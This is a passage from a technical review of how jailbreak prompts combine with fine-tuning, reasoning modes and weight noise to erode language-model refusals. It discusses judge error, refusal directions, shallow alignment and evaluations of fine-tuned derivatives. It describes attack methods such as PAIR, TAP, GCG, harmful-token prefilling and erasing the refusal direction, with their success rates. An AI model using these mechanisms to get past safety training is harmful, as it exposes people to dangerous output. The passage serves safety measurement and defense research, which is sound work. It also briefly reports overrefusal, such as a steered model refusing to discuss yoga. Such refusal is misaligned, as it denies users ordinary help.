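Compounding is harder to detect than a difference between two rates because the sampling errors of all four rates add to the uncertainty. With 50 requests in each test and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the compounding term is about 28 percentage points. With 520 requests, it is about 9 points. Using the same requests in all four tests usually narrows the margin, as long as the analysis pairs the results by request.

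Testing a model on more requests can't remove the variation that comes from changing the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned small models on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B complied with either 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Every fine-tuned model was less safe than its original, but how much less varied with the seed. Results from repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning. Experimenters should repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds, because with only one, they could easily mistake an unlucky seed for compounding.

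A model's refusals may vary even if nobody changes the model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 14.3% of 876 prompts fell below its threshold for consistent behaviour across random seeds and sampling temperatures.

Language-model judges add further randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) compared the usual practice of judging each attack once with a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if it is judged harmful in ten evaluations in a row. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points, with PAIR falling from 96% to 80%. They conclude that single evaluations overstate success, though requiring ten unanimous verdicts may understate it. The gap disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same answer. This makes results repeatable but not necessarily correct.

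### Judges that make different mistakes

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six jailbreak judges with human labels on the same answers. On a set of 400 answers, the most accurate judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. HarmBench's classifier agreed 88.3% of the time. The same people made JADES and that set of answers, which may have helped it, but JADES also did best on the other set Mu used.

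*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that four judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. This probably explains part of the disagreement with Mu, but not all of it, because most judges did fairly well on Mu's other set, which also left out refusals.

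Even a judge with constant error rates can distort a test for compounding. If a judge misses a share *m* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, a true success rate *p* appears as *f* + *p*(1 − *m* − *f*). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports an *m* of 16.4% and an *f* of 37.9% for its panel of judges. It warns against reading its absolute rates as precise, and instead grades systems against a fixed reference.

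That comparison works for ranking systems but not necessarily for measuring compounding. Suppose the Qwen3-8B figures were exactly right and a judge with those error rates scored the same answers. Direct requests would appear to succeed 38.4% of the time with reasoning off and 39.1% with it on, while jailbreaks would appear to succeed 49.1% and 59.8% of the time. The measured compounding would shrink from 21.9 to 10.0 percentage points. In log-odds, turning reasoning on would appear to raise success by 0.03 for direct requests and 0.44 for jailbreaks, instead of 1.01 and 1.05, so the judge's errors would make the weaknesses appear to compound when they barely do. The example exaggerates the problem, because these error rates come from answers to jailbreak prompts and plain refusals are easier to judge.

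Judging errors are a bigger problem if their rates differ between the four tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. If fine-tuning changes a model's style in a way that causes judging errors only when a jailbreak prompt is also present, the results will show compounding even if the model is no more harmful.

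The Qwen3-8B result depends on a single judge, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, used that judge and another recent one on answers from the same model, and the success rates from the two judges differed by about 30%. To correct for a judge's errors, an experimenter can have people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from each of the four tests. The experimenter can then estimate *m* and *f* separately for each test and solve the formula above for *p*.

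### Reporting only the best attack

Many jailbreak techniques have settings, and researchers often report results only for the settings that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 variants of an attack that disguises requests in an invented code. Against Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of requests and the average variant on 16%. Each request succeeded with at least one variant.

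Each of those numbers would give a different result in a test for compounding. If the success rate is already 100%, a model change can't raise it. The average includes many variants that rarely work, so it might hide a change that makes a few of them much stronger. Picking the best variant separately for each model mixes the effect of the change with the effect of switching attacks, and picking it from noisy results tends to exaggerate its success.

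An experimenter should first try the same fixed set of prompt variants on both models and report every result. This shows whether the change makes a given prompt more effective. A separate experiment can then run a new search for prompts against each model with the same budget, which is closer to what an attacker would do. If only the new search shows a large increase in successful attacks, the change has probably made different prompts effective rather than strengthened the old ones.

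### How capable the answers are

An attack success rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. Since few people can check whether weapons instructions are correct, they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers they could mark. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears:

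tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

They measured accuracy only on questions the jailbroken model answered, to separate the quality of its answers from how often the attack worked.

The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied greatly between attacks with similar success rates. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing reduced accuracy very little, as did filling the prompt with many examples of compliance. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models did not lose less accuracy.

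*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a later study by Anthropic, found the opposite trend. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them harmless biology and science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the most capable, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The later study tested 28 jailbreaks, none of which needed a language model to write it, so it left out PAIR and TAP, the attacks with the highest tax in the earlier study. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Their result shows that capable models cope well with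 obscure or cluttered prompts, but it doesn't show how well those models would answer questions that PAIR had reworded.

The jailbreak tax still applies to harder work. Across all five models, the average loss was 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary test, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% when a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out longer tasks as an agent. Although all of this evidence comes from one family of models, it is enough to make the jailbreak tax a poor safeguard for a company to rely on.

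The tax also affects how serious a combination of weaknesses is. An attacker may need an elaborate prompt to get past the original model, but only a simple one to get past a fine-tuned copy. If the simple prompt reduces accuracy less, the attacker gets better answers as well as more of them, and the success rate alone understates the damage. Heavy quantization could have the opposite effect by making the model less capable. If it doubled the success rate but halved the accuracy of the answers, the attacker would get as many correct harmful answers as before.

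## Why model changes and jailbreak prompts can add up inside the model

Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode shifted the log-odds of a harmful answer by almost the same amount for direct requests and for jailbreaks. We would expect this pattern if the model refuses when an internal score is high enough, and model changes and jailbreak prompts both lower that score. Most parts of this simple account have some experimental support, but there is also evidence that one score isn't enough to describe refusal.

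### The refusal margin

As a language model reads a request, its layers produce activations, a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Let *h* be the list at the last token of the request, and suppose that the model refuses whenever

score = *w*·*h* − *b*

is positive. Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, the product *w*·*h* multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and *b* is a threshold. The score is the request's refusal margin, its distance from the point at which the model would switch from refusing to complying.

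Suppose that a harmful request scores 2.0, that a jailbreak prompt lowers the score by 1.3, and that fine-tuning the model lowers it by 0.9:

| | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.0 (refuses) | 1.1 (refuses) |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.7 (refuses) | −0.2 (complies) |

An experimenter who tested the fine-tuning and the prompt separately would see the model refuse both times and might conclude that both were harmless.

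The two reductions don't always add exactly. Steering that adds a fixed vector *v* to *h* changes the score by *w*·*v* whatever the prompt, so it does add. Fine-tuning may alter *w* itself, and then the new score is

(*w* + Δ*w*)·(*h* + Δ*h*) − *b* = (*w*·*h* − *b*) + *w*·Δ*h* + Δ*w*·*h* + Δ*w*·Δ*h*

The second term is the prompt's effect and the third is the fine-tuning's effect. The last term appears only when both are present, and it can be positive or negative. The simple account assumes this last term is small.

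An attack success rate covers many requests, and their margins differ. Suppose the original scores follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped much like the normal distribution, with mean μ and spread *s*. If something lowers every score by *d*, the model complies with every request that started below *d*, and the log-odds of compliance are exactly (*d* − μ)/*s*. A prompt that lowers scores by 1.3 therefore adds 1.3/*s* to the log-odds, regardless of what else has lowered them.

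With μ = 2.0 and *s* = 0.5, direct requests succeed 1.8% of the time on the original model and 10.0% on the changed one. The jailbreak prompt succeeds 19.8% of the time on the original model and 59.9% on the changed one, whereas adding the two separate increases in percentage points would predict only 28.0%. This gap can arise without any special interaction between the prompt and the change, but it requires every request to lose about the same amount, which is a strong assumption.

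### Refusal in the first few tokens

The first token of the answer gives a concrete example of such a score. The model's last layer gives every possible next token a number called a logit, which is the dot product of the activations *h* with that token's weights. The logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" therefore also has the form *w*·*h*, where *w* is the difference between the two tokens' weights. If the model sampled between only those two tokens, this gap would equal the log-odds of refusing.

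The first few words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this with 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the experimenters made it start with a particular apology. When both models were given the same harmful answers, they assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens but similar probabilities to the rest.

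Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model's answers reliably start with a refusal, training rarely reaches the later part of a harmful answer.

Shallow alignment makes the initial margin matter more. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of starting one multiplied by the probability of finishing it once started. If those are 1% and 95%, the probability of a complete harmful answer is about 1%. An attack that raises only the probability of starting, to 60%, raises the probability of a complete answer to 57%.

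To test whether this weakness was common to several attacks, Qi and colleagues gave the chat model further training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They measured these attack success rates before and after:

| Attack | Original | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Starting the answer with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
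| Adding an optimized suffix to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

One intervention weakened attacks through the prompt, the decoding settings and the answer, as expected if all three exploited the same margin. But about half of the new safety examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, so depth may not explain all of the improvement.

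A second experiment better isolates the effect of the opening tokens. Standard fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues penalized changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later tokens, fine-tuning on the same data raised the rate to only 4.6%.

Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that carries out preference training in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, this method suppressed the text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference optimization did. Even a model with shallow alignment seems to retain the information it would need to stop. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's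 turn into the middle of a harmful answer, and could tell from the activations at those tokens that the text was harmful. The signal grew clearer as the answer went on.

### The refusal direction

If a single score controls refusal, it should be possible to find *w* in the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation over harmless instructions from the average over harmful ones, which gives a vector that points from harmless towards harmful.

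Erasing this direction from the activations made the models comply with most of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

Arditi and colleagues also tested whether a jailbreak prompt affects the same refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with an optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when there was no suffix or a random one. With the optimized suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests, because attention heads that normally attend to the instruction shifted to the suffix. So editing a model and changing a prompt can both reduce activation along the same direction,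 at least in one small model with one suffix.

Another of their results suggests that refusal doesn't depend on this direction alone. After they erased it from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate on HarmBench requests was 79.9% without the default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. If only the direction mattered, the system prompt should have made little difference after it was erased. Qwen models showed no such gap between the two conditions.

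### What jailbreak prompts do to refusal components

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested seven jailbreak methods on five models. In each model, they identified the attention head that most strongly promotes words of refusal (the refusal head) and the one that most strongly promotes words of agreement (the affirmation head). The table shows values for Llama-2-7B-Chat, scaled so that the refusal head's value is 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head's is 1 on harmless ones.

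| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rewording inside a task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
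| PAIR (iterative rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

He and colleagues conclude that every method suppresses refusal and strengthens affirmation, but their figures vary more by method than that suggests. GCG and PAIR left this refusal head almost unchanged and acted on the affirmation head, while GPTFuzz did nearly the reverse. Both patterns can fit a single margin, the push to refuse minus the push to agree, because an attack can shrink it by weakening the first or strengthening the second.

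AutoDAN fits this explanation less well, because it barely affected the affirmation head and only partly suppressed the refusal head. In an example that He and colleagues followed token by token, the model began its answer to an AutoDAN prompt with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. A score taken at the first token would have classed that answer as a refusal.

The same attack can also work differently on different models. GPTFuzz cut the refusal head's activity to 0.28 in Llama-2-7B-Chat but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B, a related chat model. Across the five models, the shift in the two heads correlated at 0.64 to 0.79 with how harmless a classifier trained on the model's activations rated the prompt. He and colleagues used the classifier's own direction to choose the words by which they identified the heads, which makes these correlations less impressive.

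### The safety basin

A model change can reduce the margin without altering any measured refusal rate. This may be what happens in the "safety basin" that Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found by adding random perturbations to the weights of four open models. They asked each perturbed model 80 harmful questions from AdvBench. Small perturbations left the attack success rate unchanged, but at some distance from the original weights it jumped, almost like a step, whereas the models' general abilities declined gradually. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as the set of random perturbations, up to a chosen size, for which the attack success rate stays below a threshold.

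On the margin account, the floor of the basin looks flat because each answer counts only as a refusal or a success. The scores may be falling the whole time, and the success rate jumps when many of them pass zero together. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Basins appeared when they marked whole answers right or wrong, but the landscape was smooth when they used the probabilities the model assigned to answers. They don't think thresholds are the full explanation, because the wording of answers inside a basin often changed while the result stayed correct.

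The direction of a change matters much more than its size. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated with 99% confidence that, at one small scale of noise, over 90% of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. But when they searched for a worst direction, they found one along which a short step destroyed the model's abilities. Geometry partly explains the difference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component of a random vector along any particular direction is typically about 1/64 of the vector's length, so random noise changes *w*·*h* far less than a vector of the same length along *w* does.

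Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Along the path to an official fine-tune, the basin was about as wide as for random noise, and the fine-tuning data probably resembled the original training data. The basin was narrower for fine-tuning on general instructions. With harmful data, the safety basin collapsed, but the model's mathematics and coding abilities survived.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also give a reason to treat prompts and weight changes as movements in one space. A model's first layer multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *W*. If someone changes the matrix by δ*W*, and there is a change of input δ*x* for which *W*δ*x* = δ*W* *x*, then

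(*W* + δ*W*)*x* = *W*(*x* + δ*x*)

and the later layers can't distinguish the altered model from the altered input. This holds exactly for the first layer only, and the required δ*x* may not correspond to any text that a person could type.

### Noise can also weaken a jailbreak

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found less stability than Peng and colleagues did. They sent HarmBench requests, without jailbreak prompts, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate was 10.7% for the original model, 14.7% to 16.7% with noise in the weights, and up to 25.7% with noise in the activations. Quantization also raised the rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training leaves a sharp boundary between refusal and compliance, and that small deviations can push the model across it.

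The choice of requests could explain much of the disagreement. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the same model with a safety-minded system prompt complied with only 0.38% of AdvBench requests, so almost all of those requests probably had large margins. A test set on which the model already fails 10.7% of the time must include many requests close to the threshold, which are the first to flip.

The highest figures in *Aligned but Fragile* should be read with some caution. At the strongest activation noise, one automated judge rated 62.7% of answers harmful and another only 23.3%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, also rose from 8.3 to 22.3, so the noise had damaged much more than its ability to refuse.

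Liu and colleagues also tried to enlarge the margin directly. After ordinary safety training, they added a short stage that tests the model under random changes to its weights and favours updates that hold up well under those changes. The attack success rate on the undisturbed model stayed about the same, at 7.0% compared with 6.7% without the added stage. Under severe quantization, the added stage lowered the rate from 14.7% to 12.3%. The gain is small, but it illustrates how two models can refuse equally often in a standard test and still differ in how well they withstand changes to their weights.

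None of those tests included a jailbreak prompt. When Peng and colleagues sent existing jailbreak prompts to slightly perturbed copies of Llama 2 and Vicuna, their success rate fell significantly. If every weakness simply lowered the score, the success rate should have risen.

One explanation is that noise widens the spread of scores without changing their average. In the logistic example, doubling the spread halves all the log-odds. Direct requests that succeeded 1.8% of the time would then succeed 11.9% of the time, while a prompt that succeeded 90% of the time would drop to 75%. Noise would therefore help weak attacks and hurt strong ones, which fits both sets of experiments. The jailbreak prompts were also probably tuned so closely to the original weights that any disturbance spoiled them. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead search for prompts that work on several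 perturbed copies of the model. Under either explanation, a change that acts mainly as noise won't add a constant amount to the log-odds of every attack.

### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that training a model to make the margin immune to rewording has a downside. Chen, Liu and Cao represent a request by the numbers that stand for its tokens, and imagine changing these numbers gradually towards those of its jailbreak version. They assume that, at each point, movement in some directions changes which harm the model identifies in the request. These directions form a subspace *U*, and a small step at right angles to *U* preserves the meaning.

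Let *g* be the gradient of the model's answer-or-refuse signal, which gives the signal's rate of change for movement in each direction. It splits into two parts,

*g* = *g*ᵤ + *R*

where *g*ᵤ lies inside *U* and *R* is at right angles to it. A small step Δ that keeps the meaning intact changes the signal by *R*·Δ. *R* is a refusal-escape direction. If it were zero, a small edit could change the model's refusal only by changing what the request meant.

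Chen, Liu and Cao prove that *R* is an exact sum of contributions from the network's parts. Some come from attention and feed-forward layers, which training can shape freely. Training can't directly set the other three kinds, which vanish only under special conditions. The first comes from the steps that rescale activations, and the second from the connections that carry a layer's input past it. The third, which they call the terminal source, is the part of the answer-or-refuse signal that the model's reading of the harm doesn't explain.

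To make *R* zero for a whole region of harmful requests, the attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel the other contributions everywhere in that region. Most of a language model is made up of analytic functions, which are very smooth. The proof uses the fact that two analytic functions that agree throughout a small region also agree everywhere in the connected region around it. Exact cancellation on harmful requests would therefore determine what the same layers do on nearby harmless requests. If good answers to those harmless requests require the layers to do anything different, no setting of the weights can produce both exact cancellation and good answers.

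This result depends on a condition that Chen, Liu and Cao acknowledge they haven't proved real models meet. They also acknowledge that making *R* small may be enough in practice. The theorem doesn't cover near misses, because an analytic function can come arbitrarily close to the required values on harmful requests and still behave quite differently on harmless ones. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's experiments provide better evidence for a practical trade-off, since every kind of safety training in them made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many more harmless questions.

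Chen, Liu and Cao tested five models and five attacks, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination of model and attack. Many requests became successful jailbreaks within the first 5% of the slide, and *R* accounted for nearly all the local movement from refusing to answering. The result for *R* was hard to avoid because they used a single direction to represent everything that affects the meaning, in a space with many thousands of dimensions. Nearly any movement would have fallen mostly outside that direction. They list comparisons with failed jailbreaks and with harmless rewordings as future work.

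The analysis is still useful for thinking about combinations, because a model change alters the gradient, and therefore *R*, which can make the same rewording more or less effective. This is the mixed term Δ*w*·Δ*h* again, and the theory doesn't require it to be small.

### More than one margin

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) provides the best evidence that many jailbreaks share a mechanism. For each type of jailbreak, the researchers computed the average change it makes to a model's activations. They then subtracted this average from the activations while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. In four models, the average success rate fell from 100% to less than 14%, and usually to less than 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%.

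In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion after studying 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 attack methods. They trained classifiers called probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether the prompt would jailbreak the model. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack methods included in their training, but often did worse than guessing on a method left out of it. Non-linear probes were also better than linear ones at guiding changes to the activations to make a model comply or refuse, which suggests that a single weighted sum of activations misses part of what makes a jailbreak work.

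The two studies may describe different stages of the model's processing. Attacks could alter the activations in different ways, as Kirch and colleagues found, and still all lower one score near the output. Subtracting any vector that lowers this score would raise it, which would explain why a vector that Ball and colleagues computed from one attack also worked against others. But if one linear score at the end of the prompt determined whether an attack succeeded, a linear probe trained on many attacks should have found that score and worked on new attacks.

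Other work has divided refusal further. *Minionese* (2026) describes a study by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions, spanning several dimensions, could each control refusal. It also describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering along any of them had much the same effect: fewer harmful answers came with more refusals of harmless requests. The directions therefore seem to be separate inputs to a shared mechanism.

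If a model has separate checks, a prompt and a model change together can succeed more often than a single margin predicts. For example, if two independent checks each miss 10% of harmful requests and the model complies only when both miss, direct requests succeed 1% of the time. A prompt that makes the first check miss 90% of requests raises this to 9%. A model change that weakens the second check equally also gives 9%. Together they give 81%, while adding their separate effects in log-odds predicts 49%. If the prompt and the model change both weakened only the first check, the second would still stop 90% of requests, so the combination would succeed at most 10% of the time.

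Nearly all of these experiments used open models that answer without reasoning first. A model that reasons first could turn towards or away from a harmful answer at many points. A model trained, like GPT-5, to give the safe part of an answer may not make one overall choice between refusing and complying. The margin account probably fits both kinds of model less well.

### What would refute a shared margin

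The account predicts that a given model change will shift the log-odds of success by about the same amount for every jailbreak prompt, as long as the success rates stay well away from 0% and 100%. An experimenter can check this without looking inside the model. Unequal shifts would count against the logistic version with equal losses for every request. Pangu-Embedded-7B looks like an exception, since reasoning mode shifted the log-odds much more for direct requests than for jailbreak prompts.

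If a change made one jailbreak prompt clearly more successful and another clearly less successful on the same requests, that would be stronger evidence against a shared margin, because lowering a shared margin can't make a prompt less successful. To rule out noise and over-tuned prompts as explanations, the experimenter should use prompts that nobody optimized against either model, repeat the change with several random seeds, and check that both effects persist.

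Researchers with access to the activations could test the mechanism itself. They would fix *w* and *b* using the original model and direct requests, then measure the score with neither the change nor the prompt, with each alone, and with both. If the model often complied while the score was well above zero, or still refused after the score fell as predicted, the shared-margin explanation would be wrong. None of the studies described here measured the score under all four conditions.

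## Fine-tuning as a precondition

Fine-tuning alters the same weights that safety training shaped, so it can weaken refusal even if nobody intends it to. Many studies have measured this with direct requests, and a few have attacked fine-tuned models with jailbreak prompts. Far fewer have done both on the same models, and an analyst needs both measurements to tell whether a fine-tune makes a later jailbreak prompt more likely to succeed.

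### Harmless training data

The best-known early result comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers (Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, which also contains images), making one pass through each collection. They sent each model 330 direct harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

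| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly between rows because each collection came with its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the damage. New training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training a model to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless. After fine-tuning, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than others, so a safety test with few such requests would underestimate the damage.

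Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's log-odds of giving a harmful answer by about 2.1. If the increase were the same with a jailbreak prompt, a prompt that worked 20% of the time on the original model would work 67% of the time on the fine-tuned one. This experiment used only direct requests, so it can't confirm that prediction.

More recent results are mixed. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless recordings can weaken refusal in models that accept speech, depending on the design of the audio encoder. Fraser and colleagues found in 2025 that every small model they fine-tuned on harmless text became less safe. But in *Safety Offset Learning*, three recent open models stayed about as safe as before after training on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Their average harmfulness scores on AdvBench were between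 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with at least 4.59 after training on openly harmful examples.

Newer models may withstand fine-tuning better, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Qi and colleagues trained on whole datasets rather than 1,000 examples, and tested the models on their own 330 requests rather than on AdvBench. The scoring method doesn't explain the gap, because their average scores also rose, from 1.05 to 1.79 for Llama 2 after training on Alpaca.

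*Safety Offset Learning* also offers a more specific explanation of when harmless data does damage. If the original model would have answered a training request anyway, the example does little to change how it refuses. If the model was inclined to refuse, the example pushes it towards answering, and this can carry over to harmful requests. The researchers tested this with four sets of 100 harmless examples that shared the same answers but differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused the requests. As the share of refusals rose from 6% to 88%, the model's harmfulness score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03.

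However, training on requests that the original model refused did not always weaken refusal in general. The original model refused the requests in two other training sets 94% and 91% of the time, but training on one led to an attack success rate of 5% on AdvBench and training on the other led to 69%. In the first case, the model could learn a narrow exception that applied only to requests like those in the training set. In the second, it could not, and its refusal weakened in general. The researchers ran each version only once, but a gap of 64 points is unlikely to be due to the random seed.

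Most of the insurer's old conversations about claims would probably cause no trouble, but a few might look suspicious to the original model, such as a customer's question about how investigators recognise a staged accident. Before training, the software firm could run the original model on the requests and look closely at any it refuses. Screening the data for harmful content would miss these conversations because they are harmless. An ordinary quality check after training wouldn't reveal the problem either. In one model that had become much more willing to answer harmful requests, the refusal rate on ordinary instructions rose only from 3.0% to 3.5%.

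### Automated attacks on public fine-tunes

*Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested fine-tuned models that other people had published. The researchers attacked each model with TAP, the branching search for jailbreak prompts, using the 50-request subset of AdvBench and three runs per model. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

The paper concludes that fine-tuned models lose much of their safety training. In its results for the Llama-3-8B family, the difference looks large, with an attack success rate of 62% for Meta's instruct model and 100% for three of four derivatives. However, the paper lists the instruct model as the parent of all four, and this contradicts the developers' own descriptions.

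Nous Research's *Hermes 2 Pro* model card lists the starting point as Meta's base model, which had no refusal training to lose. Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes (2024) also started from the base model for *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*. They call the result "uncensored" and say they filtered the training data to remove alignment. *Hermes 2 Theta Llama 3 8B* is a mixed case, because Nous Research merged the weights of Hermes 2 Pro with those of Meta's instruct model and then trained the merged model further.

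| Model | Attack success rate | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | Meta's own refusal training |
| SQLCoder | 68% | Instruct model, according to Kumar and colleagues |
| Hermes 2 Theta | 100% | Merge of Hermes 2 Pro and the instruct model |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 100% | Base model |
| Dolphin 2.9 | 100% | Base model, with refusals removed on purpose |

The results for Hermes 2 Pro and Dolphin can't show that fine-tuning accidentally destroys refusal, and those for Hermes 2 Theta can't show it clearly. The remaining model is SQLCoder, which its makers trained to write database queries. TAP's success rate rose from 62% to 68%, or from 31 to 34 of 50 requests. The margin of error on that difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so the comparison is compatible with a large loss of safety, no loss or a gain.

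Other families in the study have similar problems. Three derivatives came from parents on which TAP already succeeded at least 98% of the time, leaving almost no room for an increase. TAP succeeded 60% of the time on Code Llama and 48% on Llama 2's chat model, but the paper's table lists Code Llama's parent as the Llama 2 base model, so the 12-point gap isn't a before-and-after comparison either. TAP succeeded 100% of the time on two derivatives of Llama 3.1, compared with 64% on their listed parent. These two would be better evidence of accidental loss if their makers did start from the instruct model.

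Even a comparison with the right parent model couldn't test for compounding, because Kumar and colleagues didn't report success rates for direct requests. A model whose maker removed its refusals would probably answer many of those 50 requests without any jailbreak prompt, in which case TAP added little. TAP also searches for new prompts for each model, so the higher rates may partly reflect different prompts.

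It is also somewhat unclear what the percentages measure. They are all multiples of 2%, which fits a single run of 50 requests, but an average of three runs would often fall between those multiples. If the study counted a request as broken when any of the three runs succeeded, its rates would be higher than those from a single run.

The 100% figures still matter to the insurer. A company that picked one of these derivatives because Meta had tested Llama 3 would get a much less safe model than it expected, whatever the cause. The figures describe the risk of using those models, but they are little help in estimating how much safety the company would lose by fine-tuning the instruct model itself.

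### Six training objectives and five jailbreak prompts

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of uncertain parents. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, started from known instruct models and compared six training objectives, the formulas that define what training tries to achieve. Most of their results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The objectives were:

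- Supervised fine-tuning is the standard method.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.
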